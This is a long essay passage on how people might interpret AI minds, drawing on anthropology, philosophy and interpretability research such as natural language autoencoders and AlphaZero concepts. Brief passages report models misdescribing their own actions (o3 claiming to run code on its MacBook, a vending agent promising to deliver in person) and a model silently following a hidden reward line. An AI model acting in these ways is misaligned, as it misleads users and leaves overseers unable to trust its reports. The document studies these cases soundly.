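Evans-Pritchard ate, fell ill and stubbed his toes in the same places as the Azande. Shanahan thinks that judgements about very unfamiliar minds depend on something like this shared experience. His example is the octopus. People who dived with octopuses, watched what they approached and avoided, and put new objects within their reach came to regard them as conscious, without having to find out what it is like to be one. Scientific studies supported this view, and in 2022 the British Parliament recognised octopuses as sentient in law.

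What Shanahan calls engineering an encounter requires a world of objects in space that both sides inhabit, and behaviour in which we can see a purpose. He imagines a plain white cube from the Moon that is found to be running a simulated world with an agent in it. People could meet the agent if engineers found a way to let them into the simulation. But they could not meet a simple chatbot even in principle, because it doesn't inhabit a world of objects that they could both look at or pass to each other. He thinks calling it conscious takes the word too far from its original use.

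Shanahan allows that encounters could take place in a virtual world, and the simulated island comes fairly close to one. But the researchers worked out what the agents had been doing by reading their memory files rather than by joining them on the island.

His condition is also stricter for consciousness than for belief or intention. He accepts that a model able to look things up and act on the results has a better claim to beliefs than one that can only talk, and that an agent can send a real email. A programmer and an AI agent working on the same code can both run it and see it fail. This shared activity is narrow, but it lets the programmer learn a good deal about how the agent handles failure, even though the two could never go for a walk together.

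Another obstacle, with no parallel in fieldwork, is that a user can go back to an earlier point in a conversation and get a different reply, because a model's choice of words is partly random. Shanahan suggests that a model plays a range of possible characters at once, and that each reply narrows the range. Unlike a fieldworker with a Zande host, an interpreter should therefore ask a model the same thing many times before drawing conclusions.

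Sunday Grève (2023), in *Artificial Forms of Life*, argues that a machine could share the human way of life completely.

1. Imagine that people and humanoid robots had always lived together, alike in every way except for what was in their heads, and that for thousands of years nobody noticed.
2. Words such as "think" and "pain" would have developed to cover both.
3. Our own words for the mind also developed when people knew next to nothing about brains.
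4. So nothing in the meaning of our words prevents them from applying to such robots.

The philosopher John Searle held that if we opened a humanoid's head and found no brain, we would conclude that it was only an ingenious dummy. Sunday Grève asks us to imagine that a close friend's head pops open over dinner, revealing wires, and the friend calmly starts to explain. Grève doubts that we would decide our friend had never felt anything.

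Many people would probably hesitate longer than he expects, since finding wires would be a reason to reconsider, just as finding a tape recorder is. But his argument does show that nothing in the meaning of the words rules out a mind without a brain. It offers little help with chatbots, because his robots sweat, sleep, get drunk and go through puberty. He deliberately set the standard that high. He even holds that no other animal shares any part of the human way of life, so a dog's fear only resembles ours. This seems too strict, given how much we can understand of a vervet's alarm at a leopard. But a chatbot that writes "I need a holiday" shares much less of our way of life than a vervet does.

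In *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) start from conversation, which people and chatbots share. They propose studying models with the methods of linguistic anthropology, and try these methods on a notorious 2023 exchange between the journalist Kevin Roose and Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot. When Roose asked for its internal code name, the chatbot refused, but it apologised and gave a reason, as polite English speakers do to soften a refusal. Later it asked Roose what he thought about being human, and he ignored the question, which was rude by the ordinary rules of conversation.

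This analysis deliberately leaves out the inner states of both parties, so the gaming problem does not arise. It shows that the chatbot had a working grasp of when to answer, apologise or change the subject, and it makes the conversation much less mysterious. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Computational Hermeneutics* that evaluations of AI should be repeated, involve people, and take account of the setting. But the analysis cannot explain why Sydney went on to declare its love for Roose. Geertz understood the young widower's smile by connecting it with the rest of his life in Java, whereas Sydney had hardly any life outside the conversation for an anthropologist to connect the declaration with.

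A model that learns only from writing also misses private conversations, such as those from which Collins learned that physicists no longer took Weber seriously. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large language models and scientific discourse* that such a model's grasp of a subject is therefore weakest where the science is newest.

Collins and Thorne support this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, sees the host open another with no prize behind it, and may then switch. ChatGPT failed a deliberately silly version in 2023, and models solved it about a year later. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had written about the failure or corrected it by hand, not because the models reasoned better. They also made up a new version, and the models' answers to it were starkly different from people's. They expect the models' answers to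 become like people's in the same way.

The point about private talk is convincing as long as nobody records the conversations and trains a model on them. The explanation of the Monty Hall results is harder to accept as a general rule, because it attributes every later success to people's writing. It would fail for any problem that a model solved before anyone had written down the answer. The practical warning to interpreters still stands, because a model that calls a recent paper "controversial" may not have the evidence that a physicist would have for using the word.

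### Asking the model

People learn more about what someone thinks by asking than by imagining. Asking a chatbot is easy, but it helps only if the answers reflect something inside the model, and they do not always. For example, OpenAI's model o3 sometimes wrote that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

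A model's stated confidence can be checked against its accuracy. One part of *CogBattery* had models and people answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer. It then measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Correct answers | Average stated confidence | Telling right answers from wrong |
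|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.2% | 79.3% | 0.714 |
| 54 models | 65.9% | 85.9% | 0.573 |

The models' stated confidence was nearly useless, but their internal calculations contained useful information that it didn't reflect. Before choosing a word, a model calculates a probability for each candidate. When the researchers used these probabilities instead of the stated confidence, the score rose to 0.763 for the 41 models with enough data, slightly above the human figure.

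Models are somewhat better at predicting whether they will succeed at a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, but that most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Claude models did improve. Several of the leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Some models, but not all, became more cautious after failing.

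Models' self-assessments were also weak in other experiments. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that a model's rating of its own skill at a task is a comparatively unreliable guide to how it will do. For *SciPredict* (2026), researchers asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments and to rate how difficult each prediction was. The models' ratings bore little relation to how often they were right, although human experts' ratings of the same questions did predict where the models would succeed.

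Asking a model to explain itself may make matters worse by raising people's confidence in their predictions much more than their accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a study in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. By contrast, the couples who questioned each other became much more accurate but hardly more confident.

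*Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey, tested self-report more directly. Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, added that pattern to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Because he had put the pattern there, he could check the model's report against a known fact. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the pattern and named the concept in only about 20% of trials. Copying cannot easily explain these successes, since nothing in the conversation revealed the concept. Later models may do better or worse.

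Experimenters cannot check a report of feeling in this way, because nobody knows what pattern to add. Developers also influence these reports. Marks and colleagues list several options, including training an assistant to deny having emotions, to sound eager to help, or to give a set answer about how uncertain the matter is. An assistant's answer when asked whether it minds being interrupted will therefore reflect the policy its developer chose.

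## Distinctions inside AI systems that have no human name

An interpreter who doubts a chatbot's account of itself can look at what happened inside it as it wrote, which Evans-Pritchard could not do with the Azande. Researchers with access to a model can read every number in it, change any of them, and see how its behavior changes. But there are a great many numbers, and none of them is labeled.

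### Finding, measuring and changing a representation

A language model processes text in stages called layers. After each layer, it has a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). An internal representation is a pattern in these numbers that tracks some distinction, such as whether the text is in Spanish, and affects what the model does next. The pattern is often a direction. If activations for Spanish text lie further along a certain direction than those for English text, the model may be using that direction to tell the languages apart.

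In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know whether it had already planned "rabbit" at the line break.

To locate the plan, the researchers used a tool that turns an activation into a few sentences of English. For the activation at the line break, it produced sentences about a rabbit. The researchers changed every "rabbit" in these sentences to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used another tool to turn the original and edited sentences back into activations, then subtracted the original activation from the edited one to get a direction from rabbit to mouse.

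Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the rabbit sentences give (4, 1) while the mouse sentences give (1, 5). The direction from rabbit to mouse is then (−3, 4). It is 5 units long, so dividing by 5 gives a step of length 1, which is (−0.6, 0.8). We measure how far an activation lies in this direction by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in the step and adding the results. The rabbit activation scores −1.6 and the mouse activation 3.4. If the model's own activation at the line break is (5, 0), it scores −3, which is on the rabbit side. Adding five steps changes it to (2, 4), which scores 2 and is much nearer to mouse.

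When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed the real activation far enough in this direction, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". One of its new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The change worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The researchers might also have made the word "mouse" more likely without affecting any plan.

They avoided this problem in an experiment where a user asked for an odd number but the model's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the English description of the model's activation, and used the difference as a direction. Pushing the activation that way produced more odd numbers than pushing it in a random direction. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a number,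 so the direction was probably related to reward itself. But the effect depended on small details of the prompt.

### Distinctions for which people may have no concept

The researchers knew what these directions meant because they had made them from English sentences. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether a model could also use distinctions that no human concept captures. They call these distinctions xeno-representations. They define three sets.

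- M contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses.
- H contains the members of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them.
- X contains the rest of M, and its members are the xeno-representations.

A new distinction is not necessarily a xeno-representation. People who had never heard of mermaids could understand one as half woman and half fish. Pierucci and colleagues' examples of xeno-representations are stranger, and all are hypothetical. One is a scale that runs from love to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The model represents each end as a list of numbers, so averaging the two always gives a midpoint. That midpoint would be interesting only if the model used it, for example if activations near it changed the model's writing in some regular way.

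They also distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can say where it is, when it is active and what happens if they change it. To interpret it, they must also say in human terms what distinction it represents. They might find that a pattern is active when a model processes certain proofs, pieces of music and quarrels, and that removing it changes how the model plans, but not know what these things have in common. Someone who knew how sperm whales used a coda, but had no words for it, would be in much the same position. These researchers could recognise the pattern by its effects, whereas Davidson's linguist could recognise a foreign scheme only by translating it.

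Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for patterns that researchers can find repeatedly, that change the model's behaviour when altered, and that researchers have tried and failed to interpret. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it cannot show that a candidate belongs in X, because the right concept may be one that nobody has thought to try.

It is also unclear what counts as an "adequate" human concept. In one of Pierucci and colleagues' imaginary examples, a pattern responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising cadence in music and a legal exception that changes the meaning of a rule. We could describe all of these as upsetting an expectation. They reply that the model might be drawing a more precise distinction that this description only approximates. But different people's concepts often match only approximately, so we would need to know how poor an approximation has to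 be before we say that no human concept fits.

### What the counting argument proves

Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical argument that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions.

1. A property of a model's internal states is any set of those states, namely the ones that have the property.
2. Suppose there are infinitely many possible states, as there would be if the numbers in an activation could have unlimited decimal places.
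3. A description is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions can go in one numbered list.
4. No numbered list can contain every set of states.
5. So some properties have no finite description.

The fourth step is a theorem of the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor. Given any numbered list of properties, we can choose a different state for each number. We can then define a new property that the first state has exactly when it lacks the first property on the list, that the second state has exactly when it lacks the second property, and so on. The new property differs from each property on the list in at least one state, so it is not on the list.

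The argument is valid, but it also applies to the points on a ruler. There are more sets of points than descriptions, and nobody concludes from this that rulers are beyond human understanding. The argument proves that some possible properties have no finite description, but it doesn't show that any trained model uses one. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that only experiments can show which properties a model uses.

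They also point out that real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real model has a finite number of states. With N states there are 2^N properties, and we could describe each property with a string of N digits, writing 1 for each state that has it and 0 for each state that doesn't. A device with only ten on/off switches has 1,024 states and about 10^308 properties. Most properties have no description much shorter than the full string, because there are far fewer short strings than properties. Fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter. With 300 switches, the full string would have more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

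However, a real model cannot use most of these properties either. Its code and stored numbers fit on a finite set of disks, and together they describe every distinction it computes. So if X has any members, they have finite descriptions, but people cannot turn those descriptions into concepts they can use. We cannot determine by counting whether any such distinctions exist.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) considers the same possibility under the name "alien concepts" and conjectures that few or none of them are vital to how a model behaves. It argues that interpretability research seems to depend on this, since researchers could not get far if they couldn't understand most of a model's concepts. That is a reason to hope the conjecture is right, but it isn't evidence for it.

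### Whether researchers find human concepts because they look for them

So far, researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside models. Pierucci and colleagues suspect that this is partly because of the methods researchers use. To build a probe, for example, researchers choose a concept such as truth, collect examples of true and false sentences, and train a simple program to tell them apart using the model's activations. The probe can at most find the concept they chose to label. Similarly, a historian who leaves honour off the list of possible motives will miss it when it explains what people did.

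The chess program AlphaZero is a good test of this suspicion because it learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could still recover many human chess concepts from its activations. The researchers also broke the activations into components without using any labels, and several of these components made sense to people. The human concepts in AlphaZero therefore cannot all be a product of the labels.

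This doesn't show that every component made sense. People still had to examine the components and decide what they meant, and a researcher is more likely to write about one that tracks a threat to the king than one that seems to track nothing. Chess is also a human invention, and its rules may lead any good player to some of the same concepts. We have even more reason to expect a language model to share our concepts, since it learns from what people write.

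### Turning activations into sentences

The tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on the couplet are the two halves of a natural language autoencoder. One half, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it in English. The other half, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The researchers train them together, without telling them which concepts to look for. They measure success by this formula:

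share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gave an average squared error of 10 and the reconstructions gave 3, the share recovered would be 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The 60 to 80% figure doesn't measure how much of these activations people can understand. People might be able to understand the rest too, because the shortfall could come from what a description of a few hundred words leaves out, or from the reconstructor's errors. A description can also help the reconstructor without explaining anything. For example, an activation depends entirely on the text the model has read, so a copy of the model could reproduce it exactly from a quotation of the whole text.

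*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) indicates how much quotation alone can achieve. One experimental autoencoder received activations from 12 consecutive positions in a text. On average, its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary autoencoder. The experimental autoencoder recovered a share of about 0.8, but a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, recovered 0.64.

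The training also does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that they stay in fluent English because of how the training starts and a penalty for drifting from that starting point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both halves on summaries written by another Claude model, so the method starts from human language, though not from human labels. When they left out this stage, some verbalizers produced garbled text even though the share recovered rose.

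*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether reconstruction can pick out a true description of an activation. Across 40 conversations, the true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When compared with fluent descriptions of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims, it scored higher only 56 to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. In these tests, reconstruction reliably matched descriptions to activations but was not much better than chance at detecting false details.

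Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating the descriptions into French hardly reduced the share recovered, which suggests that the descriptions' meaning matters, not just their wording. The descriptions were also more reliable about general themes than about details. For example, one correctly indicated that a text was about Korean historical records, but named a source that the text did not mention. An autoencoder's descriptions could therefore get the subject right often enough to identify an activation, even if their individual claims are unreliable.

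Even so, the descriptions have helped to explain some puzzling behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Russian kept appearing in the descriptions before anything in the question suggested it, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They then found examples there in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. This is good evidence that the descriptions reflected something real. But people already have the concept of Russian, and an autoencoder that produces only English is poorly suited to finding distinctions that English lacks.

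### Words that a model is ready to use

Another method starts from the model's own vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each token that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. Researchers calculate how a tiny change in an activation would affect the model's final layer, then average the result over a thousand texts to remove effects specific to one context. When applied to a new activation, the lens ranks the words the model is ready to use.

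When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. But the lens listed words such as "halfway", "done" and "consciousness", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. Researchers can also swap the amounts of two words in an activation, without changing the rest, to see whether the model behaves differently.

The researchers call the part of the model's activity that the lens can read the J-space. Most of the model's representations lie outside it, and the model still writes fluently when the J-space is suppressed, although it has trouble with more complex reasoning. An experiment with Spanish suggests that representations outside the J-space can still involve familiar human concepts. *J-Space*, an explanatory article, reports that the model used the fact that a text was in Spanish both for automatic language processing and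 for explicit reports and flexible reasoning. An intervention on the J-space disrupted only the reports and reasoning. The automatic processing continued outside the J-space and still depended on the text being in Spanish.

So the lens shows what a model is ready to put into words, not what people can understand. It also misses concepts that take more than one token to name, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless. Both the lens and the autoencoder give their results in words, so if there are distinctions without human names, neither method is likely to identify them.

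### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn a distinction before anyone can say what it is. The squire learned to recognise insults this way. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried a four-step method for teaching chess players concepts that AlphaZero used and people did not.

1. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for directions in its activations that separated them.
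2. They kept a direction only if another program could learn from positions that illustrated it and then choose better moves in new positions of the same kind.
3. They discarded directions that patterns in human games could already account for.
4. They turned the positions that best illustrated the remaining directions into puzzles.

Four grandmasters first tried to solve a set of chess puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody had to name or explain the concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim mention in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that all four had won a world championship title in classical, blitz or women's chess.

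| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the percentages are based on few puzzles. They are consistent with 12 puzzles in each set for three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the group went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, and the fourth player got just one more right than before. No comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, or from easier puzzles in the last set. The players also learned some concepts better than others.

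The researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn, so the study was unlikely to find one that people could not. A player may also have found AlphaZero's move for a different reason. Still, players this strong are unlikely to have improved so much by luck, and the study makes it likely that an expert can learn at least part of an unfamiliar machine concept from examples.

This is a problem for the definition of X. Before the training, these concepts would have looked like xeno-representations to anyone who went by what grandmasters already knew. But if H includes concepts that people could learn, these concepts belonged in H all along. In that case, people's failure to recognise a pattern today is only weak evidence that it belongs in X, since they may not have had the right training.

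The researchers found the concepts by inference. The grandmasters learned them by something closer to immersion, because they tried cases, saw where they had gone wrong and tried new ones, without ever receiving a rule. But this immersion was very limited. They and AlphaZero already shared a board, a set of rules and the aim of winning, and they could not ask it why it had made a move.

No shared activity teaches people to recognize whatever pattern connects proofs, music and quarrels in a language model. But researchers could show people texts, ask them to guess whether the pattern was active when the model processed each one, and tell them the answer each time. If people learned to guess correctly for texts they had not seen, they would have learned something about the distinction even if nobody could name it. They might have learned only an outward sign that usually accompanies the pattern,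 so researchers would also need to test them on texts where one is present without the other.

### Coining words for machine concepts

People who had learned such a distinction would want a word for it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that we need new words both for machine concepts that people should learn and for human concepts that we want to teach machines. They think familiar words encourage us to see what we expect. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers called part of a network a "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked how positive a text was. Calling it "sentiment-M" instead, with M for machine, would remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't discovered.

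A useful word has to be general enough to use again and specific enough to tell people something. Hewitt and colleagues give "doomscroll" as an example of a precise new word. People must also be able to learn the concept with some help, which is one reason researchers taught AlphaZero's concepts to chess champions rather than beginners.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that we may be able to describe anything new with the words we already have, but they argue that long descriptions are awkward to use. If English had no word for a house, people could describe one every time, but they would find it hard to build words like "houseboat" or "courthouse" from that description. This is a good reason to coin words. The example also shows that lacking a word is much less serious than lacking a concept, since anyone who can follow the long description already understands what the new word would mean.

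Hewitt and colleagues teach a model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary and adjusting only the numbers that represent it. They made words for the length of an answer and for variety among answers, which are human concepts. They also made one for what the model itself treats as a good answer. People can learn something about the model by asking for answers that are good in this sense and studying what they get.

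*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) took the idea further by asking models what their new words meant. In one test, researchers trained a word to make a model give incorrect answers, then asked the model a series of questions about the word. Its replies described incorrect answers. We can trust this self-report more than most because the researchers knew what they had trained the word to do. New words also worked better than a few examples for getting answers that combined several qualities, such as being short and containing numbers.

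In these tests, the researchers started with concepts they already had. The results show that a new word can teach a model a human concept, and that the model can sometimes describe that concept. They are weaker evidence that a new word can teach people a machine's concept, because nobody tested whether people who studied the word could apply it to new cases, as the grandmasters had to with new puzzles.

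For now, someone who learns what such a word means by studying a model's answers is using inference, like a stranger who watches knights throw down their gloves. The learning would become immersion if people used the word with a model for months, found out when they misused it, and eventually applied it without stopping to think, as Collins learned to talk about gravitational waves.
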